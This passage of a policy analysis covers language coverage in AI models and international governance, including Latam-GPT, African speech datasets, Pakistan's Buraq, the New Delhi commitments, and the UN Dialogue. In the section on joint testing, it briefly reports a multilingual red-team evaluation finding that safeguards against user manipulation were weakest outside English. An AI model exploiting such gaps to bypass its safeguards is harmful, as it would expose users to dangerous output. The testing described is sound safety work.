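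Private companies lead and fund most of this national project, using Nvidia's chips and software. Indosat's majority owner is a joint venture between Qatari and Hong Kong groups, so the partner described as sovereign answers largely to foreign shareholders. Anyone can download the models, which limits the harm if those shareholders withdraw their support.

### Latam-GPT

Latin America would seem an easier place to pool effort, because two languages cover most of it. Existing models also serve Spanish and Portuguese well. A Spanish speaker can already get answers nearly as good as an English speaker's, although the promoters of Latam-GPT, a model led by Chile's national AI centre CENIA, argue that Spanish and Portuguese make up only about 4% and 2% of large models' training data. The case for Latam-GPT rests on regional content, such as Peruvian institutions or Colombian usage. *Chile launches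 open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026) describes the model as meant to counter linguistic bias and the cultural limits of existing models.

About 60 institutions from 15 countries helped build the model, which was trained on more than 300 billion tokens of Spanish and Portuguese, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). The team started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training on that much text would take about 115,000 GPU-hours, or $230,000 at $2 an hour. This fits within the reported budget of around $550,000, most of it from the region's development bank, CAF. Brazil has set aside more than 350 times that budget for a model of its own.

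Pooling worked well for the data here. No single institution could have assembled texts from 15 countries, and the money paid for a lot. It has worked less well for computing power. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that Brazil has 92% of the region's computing capacity, according to an index of AI in 20 Latin American countries. Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil. CENIA, which produces the index with a United Nations commission, concludes that countries should join forces and depend less on the technology giants. CENIA has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures support it.

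Latam-GPT runs on Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to give CENIA $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, as well as technical help. The partners will also prepare case studies in education, health and public services. The credits are a trivial sum for Microsoft but would pay for about one more training run of the same size, so a small decision by the donor now has a large effect on the project's plans. Latin America could begin to reduce this dependence by moving the model to a Brazilian supercomputer, if Brazil agreed to share one.

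### African data and models

African researchers have pooled their efforts the longest, and with the least money from their own governments. Masakhane, a volunteer network founded in 2019, began with machine translation for languages that companies ignored. Hundreds of people took part as translators, evaluators or programmers. Its members have since helped to build tests such as IrokoBench, a set of reasoning, maths and knowledge questions that people translated into more than 15 African languages. Without such tests, few people outside a company would know how far its models lag in languages such as Yoruba.

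Speech is the larger gap, because many African languages are spoken far more than written. In African Next Voices, teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. That is around $240 an hour and an average of 500 hours per language. The recordings are enough to make speech recognition much better, but not to teach a model to write. At 9,000 words an hour, a full transcript would come to some 80 million words, perhaps a four-hundredth of the 100 billion tokens in the earlier example of continued pretraining.

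The models reflect this shortage of text. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained InkubaLM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens, some of them English and French. One pass over that text takes only about five GPU-hours by the same rule, so a lack of chips did not limit the model. Nigeria's N-ATLaS, which the government and the start-up Awarri released in September 2025, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 400 million tokens. It covers Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. Fine-tuning on that scale can improve a model's responses in Hausa but is unlikely to teach it much about Nigeria that Llama had not already learned.

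African cooperation has worked best on shared resources such as tests, recordings and trained researchers. Most of the money comes from foreign donors, including the Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm, which gave $3 million in 2025 to a Masakhane hub for African languages. Canadian and British public funds support similar work. If these donors left, the published recordings would remain, but the next 9,000 hours might never be recorded. An African government could take over funding a $2.2 million grant more easily than almost any other AI expense. Donors also influence which languages come first, although African teams do the recording.

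### Pakistan's Buraq

Pakistan joined the countries with a national model programme in October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home* (2026), the country's IT minister told a summit in Seoul that Pakistan is building Buraq, a language model trained on Urdu and regional languages, and buying computing capacity so that Pakistani data stays in the country.

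The minister placed the model last in a sequence. The sequence starts with digital identity, which already covers more than 100 million people, followed by instant payments, a secure exchange through which institutions share data, and data protection rules. The World Bank supports the project that is building the exchange. The minister argued that governments that skip these steps end up with pilots that never expand and systems that citizens distrust. An AI model might identify a family that qualifies for support, but the payment system has to deliver the money. A rented model could also identify the family, so the plan is a stronger case for Pakistan building the earlier steps than for it having Buraq.

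Pakistan and India are also unlikely to pool language data and models. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are close enough for everyday conversation, and Punjabi has tens of millions of speakers on both sides of the border, so speech recordings or a base model from one country would be useful in the other. The different scripts complicate sharing, but hostility between the governments is the larger obstacle.

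### Who owns the language data

Keeping data in the country, as Pakistan plans, determines which courts and police can reach it, but not who may train on it or who profits. These projects differ on these last two questions, and some have hardly addressed them.

Masakhane's datasets are largely open, so a student in Kampala can use them, and so can Google or OpenAI without paying. Igbo speakers may well benefit if this leads to a better chatbot, but an African start-up then has to compete with a richer company that trained on the same recordings. Lelapa AI and lawyers at the University of Pretoria have each written a licence to address this. Both licences give African users easier terms than companies from rich countries, which must pay or agree to share benefits. Lelapa's is meant to put the income into new recordings.

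Latam-GPT's promoters call the model open, but TeleSemana notes that the agreement with Microsoft does not specify the terms on which others may use, change or redistribute it. Sixty institutions contributed to the model, so the question of who can approve or refuse commercial use will eventually arise.

Korea's budget of 800 billion won for a trillion tokens, or about $600 per million, gives some idea of what good text is worth. At that price, the 100 billion tokens in the example of continued pretraining would cost $60 million, compared with $33,000 for the computing. Korea's figure probably includes expensive material written by experts, and ordinary text is much cheaper. Still, a ministry that gives away its archives in return for access to a chatbot may be giving up something worth more than it receives.

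Charging for data is difficult, though. A company that trains on a Hausa collection without permission leaves little visible evidence, and most developers keep their training data secret. A licence also works only while the collection is hard to replace. Replacing 500 hours of speech in a language with almost no recordings online is harder than replacing Spanish newspaper text, so the communities with the least data may have the best chance of setting terms for it, if they can find out who has used it.

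## Language in international negotiations over AI

Speakers of a language with few recordings may be able to set terms for a dataset, but governments have to bargain with foreign companies and one another to influence the models or the rules for them. A government can gain leverage by hosting a summit and setting its agenda, voting at the United Nations, testing models well enough that others need its results, controlling access to a market that companies want, or supplying models to other countries. In February 2026, India used a summit and its large market to win a promise about language from the biggest American AI developers.

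### The New Delhi commitments

The host of an AI summit largely decides what the summit is about. Britain devoted the first summit, in 2023, to extreme risks, and that meeting led to national safety institutes. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, by Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, describes how the Seoul summit added voluntary company commitments and how Paris turned to the public interest and access to infrastructure. New Delhi, the first host in the Global South, moved the focus to the spread of AI and its use for development.

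On 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists 11 signatories, of which seven are foreign (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) and four are Indian (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket). None is Chinese, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* cites a participant who reported almost no Chinese presence at the summit.

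The companies made two promises. The first is to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI in the economy by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The second concerns language. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), a news agency report, follows the official wording closely:

| Wording of the second commitment | What it requires |
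|---|---|
| Companies "aspire to improve AI performance" for users across the globe | Nothing that anyone could check |
| They will "evaluate multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts" | Tests in some languages, which the company chooses |
| They do so while "preserving flexibility on the choice of tools, benchmarks" and AI systems | The company also chooses the test and the model |
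| They will "collaborate with local ecosystems" on evaluations for underrepresented languages | Some joint work, with no number of languages and no date |

Vaishnaw presented the second commitment as a way to ensure that AI works effectively across languages and cultures, but the companies agreed only to test. Nothing obliges them to publish the scores or fix the weaknesses they find, and a company could satisfy the testing clause with just French, Spanish and Japanese. The loose wording was deliberate. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), India's own ministry mentioned the companies' "flexibility" when it explained the commitment.

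The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which began among the G7 countries. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes a voluntary format in which organisations disclose how they govern AI and manage its risks. A company could use it to report that it has a multilingual testing programme without revealing how well its model performs in Odia.

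### What the companies have done since

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all published multilingual tests or scores by the month of the summit, so for these signatories the commitment mostly described what they already did.

Anthropic's reporting since then has been mixed. By June it was also using the regional exam questions in INCLUDE, which fits its promise to test cultural contexts. But for Claude Fable 5.1, in September, it published only averages. A Nigerian official who could see in February that Sonnet 4.6 had become worse in Igbo could not check the new model in the same way, and the commitment does not require Anthropic to make that possible.

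At the summit, Anthropic also announced evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya (language data), Digital Green (farming) and Adalat AI (courts). Microsoft has come closest to the kind of test that local experts want. It built an evaluation suite, Samiksha, with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project and Indian community health workers, who know which words patients use and how long an answer they will read.

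Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, warn that a health test translated from English may leave out questions that Indian patients have. Tuberculosis, for example, is common in India and much rarer in the West. They call the commitment the first of its kind and credit it to years of work by researchers and campaigners, but they fear that companies will treat it as a formality. They want independent evaluators and regular publication of detailed results. At present, even companies that give researchers special access can choose who gets it.

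Five months after New Delhi, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest American signatories, cited the New Delhi commitments in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The brief covers tests for the most dangerous uses of AI, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which the forum acknowledges are mostly in English. The forum used India's demand as a reason to do more, which is some evidence that the commitment has had an effect. The brief gives advice on method but no new scores for any model.

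### A declaration without language

The New Delhi Declaration, a separate text that governments endorsed, has no passage on language. The version the AI Impact Summit (2026) issued refers to "locally relevant innovation" and to shared tools and benchmarks that everyone can "adapt to their contexts". Its only non-English text is two Indian mottoes about the welfare of all and the world as one family. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* says the Declaration emphasizes multilingual models, perhaps because the companies' commitments came out of the same summit.

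The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials sent to European delegations nine days before the summit text, is almost identical to the final version and does not mention language either. Negotiators therefore did not drop the subject in those nine days. India may have tried earlier to include it and failed, or it may have preferred to put the demand to companies, which could act on it at once.

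Eighty-seven countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the New Delhi text. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel could all endorse it because it describes nearly every initiative as voluntary. The Paris summit a year earlier drew about 60 endorsements, and the United States and Britain refused to sign. Only 12 African countries endorsed the New Delhi text, and Nigeria, where most speakers of Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo live, is not among them.

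"Full global consensus on how to govern AI is a far cry from reality," Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told TIME during the summit. Broad endorsement of the Declaration is consistent with her view, because the Declaration requires little of its signatories.

### The United Nations and the capacity to influence

In its July report, the United Nations panel on AI describes the gap between countries as one of influence as well as access. It says a country needs computing infrastructure, skilled people, and officials who can understand and regulate AI, and it lists "leverage" among the reasons to have computing power within its borders. The panel's account of this gap covers language mainly in connection with data and testing. A country without the data or experts to examine a foreign model in its own languages may have access to the model but little practical control over its safeguards.

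The panel also repeats a figure from the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The figure originated in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which counted the countries that belonged to none of seven non-UN initiatives, such as those of the G7 and the OECD. It therefore measures membership in those initiatives rather than participation in AI governance discussions generally, and it predates the New Delhi summit.

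Delegations from 163 countries have since attended the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. If 118 of the UN's 193 members were outside the earlier initiatives and 75 were inside, at least 88 of the 118 must have attended. But they had no text to vote on, and the outcome was a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia.

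Language had a small place on the agenda of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists four themes, the first of which covered the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, Christian Schlaepfer (2026), a former Swiss diplomat, had called the draft programme "predictably generic" and urged delegates to do more on language.

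Few of the large groups raised the subject of language. The Group of 77 and China (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, technology transfer and a Dialogue that leads to practical projects. Its statement refers to adapting AI to "national contexts" but does not mention languages. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of growing dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on those countries' own data.

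Campaigners also had other priorities. Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) made five demands on behalf of civil-society groups:

- an end to "AI extractivism", the taking of labour, minerals, land and energy from poorer countries;
- heavier duties for richer countries, on the model of climate agreements;
- action against corporate impunity;
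- fairer global rules on data;
- investment in public computing power for the world.

None of the five mentions language, although the first and fourth could cover recordings and texts.

The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, has asked for multilingual AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, called for AI that strengthens linguistic diversity, in a statement published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Neither the coalition nor UNESCO controls a market or a large budget for AI.

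The way blocs negotiate may partly explain why the statement by the Group of 77, the largest bloc, does not mention language. A bloc of this size tends to leave out whatever matters to only some members. Almost all of its members are short of computing power and money, but poor AI performance in local languages is much less of a problem for Spanish-speaking members than for Ethiopia. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a legal analysis of the Dialogue, notes that the group's statement, which Uruguay delivered, does not mention human rights, while Uruguay's own statement does. The analysis concludes that access to technology is the one theme on which the Dialogue might produce commitments.

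The panel itself has been a better route for people who work on poorly served languages. Eight of its members are from Africa, including Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, a co-founder of Lelapa AI. Leslie Teo, whose team makes Singapore's SEA-LION, is also a member. Their governments cannot instruct them, but the panel's report, which went to every member state, includes findings about low-resource languages. Marivate and Teo were qualified to help write it partly because they build models for such languages.

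### The proposed fund and the offers from Washington and Beijing

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion Global Fund on AI in his New Delhi speech. At the launch of the panel's report, he warned that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments will have, and he promised proposals to help countries build capacity (United Nations, 2026). The panel thinks the fund may help.

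Microsoft alone plans to invest $50 billion in AI infrastructure across the Global South by 2030, almost 17 times the fund's $3 billion target. The fund would buy few chips but a lot of language data. African Next Voices recorded speech in 18 languages for $2.2 million. At that price, a fiftieth of the fund would pay for 27 such projects, enough for nearly 500 languages, though languages with fewer speakers would probably cost more per hour of speech. Any spending on language would depend on member states asking for it, and in Geneva most asked for other things.

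In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI and promoted the American AI Exports Program, which offers allies American chips, models and services as components for their own systems. Nolan reports that he told delegates "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption is achievable" and that America wanted to help. The United States also announced $200 million to put secure, affordable smartphones into the Indo-Pacific region.

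In a new AI Opportunity Partnership, the United States and India pledged regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction. The agreement also covers energy, minerals, chips and investment, so India had trade and supply reasons to sign it. With this pledge, the United States got a large country to endorse its view of how to regulate AI.

China presents itself as the partner of developing countries in the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly passed by consensus an American-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and, a few months later, a Chinese-sponsored one on AI capacity-building. China and Zambia lead a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report from Geneva by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, emphasised inclusive governance, the digital divide and cooperation on technology, much as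 the Group of 77 did.

Chinese companies' open-weight models, which anyone can train further on local text, have been more useful to speakers of small languages than either government's speeches. They also give Beijing influence. If it goes ahead with its proposed export controls, countries that build on these models will have a strong interest in staying on the list of those that can get licences easily. This arrangement does not require Chinese companies to improve how well their models handle languages such as Amharic.

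Smaller suppliers can use the same method. The Emirati group G42 and its partners agreed at the summit to build a supercomputer in India, open to universities, start-ups and government. Under the deal, the UAE sells computing power to a country with more than a hundred times its population, though G42 itself relies on the United States for access to advanced chips.

### Testing models together

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test of AI models with partner bodies from Kenya, Britain, France, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and checked for five kinds of harm, which included testing whether users could get a model to bypass its safeguards.

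According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, safeguards against such manipulation were consistently the weakest, especially outside English, and the automated grading was unreliable. Large tests usually use a second language model to grade the answers, because people cannot read thousands of them quickly. Human experts disagreed substantially with those grades in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

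If a model cannot be trusted to judge whether an answer in Telugu is dangerous, someone who reads Telugu has to do it. Countries with little computing power can therefore contribute people who read the languages that models judge poorly. Kenya has few AI chips and was the only African participant, but it worked with Britain and Japan on how to test models. India, where nearly all Telugu speakers live, is not among the participants the forum names. A government with a small budget can join these discussions more cheaply by providing nurses, police officers and linguists to grade answers than by building a national model.

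Countries that do not take part have to accept the languages others choose. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, runs the AILuminate safety benchmark in English, French and Chinese, and plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. All of these are languages of states with a testing body, a large market or both, and none is an African language. In New Delhi, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which could widen the choice of languages if it finds money for testing.

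Influence over testing methods lets Singapore and its partners show that a safeguard fails in a particular language, but they cannot make the developer fix it or stop selling the model in the meantime.

### How European rules reach foreign companies

Unlike the testing institutes, the European Union can impose binding rules on AI developers. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. For general-purpose models, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. An American developer can avoid the law only by staying out of a market of some 450 million mostly wealthy potential customers.

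Companies can treat the two kinds of text very differently, as Meta did. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. Meta objected to the burdens the code would create, though it still had to comply with the Act. Seven months later it signed the New Delhi commitments.

The EU AI Act does not require a model to work equally well in the EU's 24 official languages, so a Maltese speaker has the same legal protection as a German speaker but a worse chatbot. The EU or India could still set a language rule through market access, by requiring companies to publish safety results in every official language as a condition of selling there. Without a summit, such a rule would apply to most of the New Delhi signatories at once.

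### Five powers compared

The table summarizes the positions of the United States, China, the EU, India and the UAE. The last column gives a norm that each has visibly shaped.

| | Language support | Compute | Market | Rules | Norm it shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Best of all, in English | About three-quarters of the world total | Under 70 million users in early 2025; home of the leading providers | Export controls on chips and, briefly, on models | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI; India's pledge to put growth before restriction |
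| China | Strong in Mandarin, with leading models of its own | 10–15% | Very large; OpenAI and Anthropic stay out | Binding rules on content; draft export controls | UN resolution on capacity-building |
| EU | Strong in the largest languages, weaker in small ones | Small share, partly public | About 450 million people, mostly wealthy | AI Act, binding on foreign providers | Incident reporting and other duties for foreign companies |
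| India | Hindi close to English; smaller languages untested or weaker | Shared pool of over 45,000 chips | About 140 million users in early 2025 | Mostly voluntary | Multilingual evaluation in the New Delhi commitments |
| UAE | English and written Arabic well served | Very large for its size, under US licence | 6–7 million users; large investment funds | Controls on re-exporting chips | None clearly |

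The UAE comes closest to having a norm through its work as a chair. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarised an earlier meeting in Geneva on behalf of the UAE and France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) offers the resulting "Ten Pillars" as possible input for the UN Dialogue, but there is no sign that any government changed a rule because of them.

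The quality of language support does not account for the differences between the rows. The UAE has excellent support in the languages its residents work in and the highest rate of AI use in the world, yet it has the weakest claim to a norm of its own. The EU's influence comes from the size and wealth of its market, and its law would reach American companies just as far if their models performed very badly in Estonian. China's UN resolution needed sponsors and votes. In the American row, good language support goes together with compute, money and the leading companies, so nobody can separate its effect from theirs.

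India is the only case in the table where language visibly played a part. It had a cause because models served its many languages unequally. If they had worked as well in Hindi, Santali and Bodo as in English, India would have had less to ask for. Companies came and signed because of India's market, which Anthropic calls its second-largest, and the prestige of sharing a stage with the prime minister. Cambodia has a stronger complaint about language than India but could not have attracted those companies.

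Five cases can't settle the question, particularly as all five are large or rich. The countries with the widest language gaps are missing because they have no comparable norm for the last column. They may lack one because poor language support weakened them, but poverty would explain it equally well.

### Leverage or an easy concession

Schlaepfer makes the best case for treating language as leverage. Governments control things that AI companies want, such as markets, public contracts, and the archives of broadcasters, courts and libraries. He proposes that governments grant access only to developers who commit to better and safer performance in local languages, and that pre-release safety tests include checks in specific languages. Countries with different languages could form a coalition because they would all be making the same demand. He sees the Dialogue as a place to build such alliances,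 with the bargaining taking place elsewhere.

Iceland's partnership with OpenAI is some evidence that language data can give a small country bargaining power. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so its market can't have interested OpenAI much, but it could offer well-kept texts in a language that few companies work on. It got help preserving Icelandic, but no control over the model.

A simple calculation suggests why such deals stop where they do. Suppose several Swahili-speaking countries together bring a provider $20 million a year, and the provider thinks there is an even chance that they would carry out a threat to shut it out. Refusing their demand then has an expected cost of $10 million a year. The outcome depends on what they ask for and on how believable the threat is:

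| Demand | Yearly cost to the provider | Chance that the countries carry out the threat | Expected yearly loss from refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better Swahili testing and data | $3 million | 50% | $10 million | Provider agrees |
| A copy of the model that they can keep | $100 million, mostly the risk of a leak | 50% | $10 million | Provider refuses |
| Better Swahili testing and data | $3 million | 10% | $2 million | Provider refuses |

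The figures are invented, but the pattern should hold widely. A state with modest leverage wins concessions on language before concessions on control, because language concessions cost the provider less. They may even pay for themselves, since better performance in Swahili attracts customers. The last row describes countries whose schools and clinics already rely on the service. Their threat to stop using it is hard to believe, so they may fail to win even language concessions. Joining a larger coalition helps because it puts more of the provider's revenue at stake.

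On the other reading, the New Delhi commitment is a concession of this kind, one that required little of the companies. They chose their own languages, tests and models, and several were already doing the work. Meta accepted the commitment after turning down the European code. The United Nations panel notes that investment in linguistic coverage would reduce dependence and open new markets for suppliers, so a company can support it out of self-interest. When Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company's promise to test them in more languages did not protect Indian users.

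The evidence so far fits the second reading better, but the commitment still has some value. Before February, an Indian official who complained about a model's Odia could cite only fairness, but now the official can also ask a signatory which languages it tests and why it left Odia out. An embarrassing answer would do companies more harm in 2027, when they are due to report on usage at the Geneva summit and the language promise will probably come up too.

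India could make the promise a condition of purchase at any time by refusing to buy models that lack published scores in its 22 recognised languages. So far, it plans instead to use its purchasing power to steer defence and other critical departments towards Indian models.
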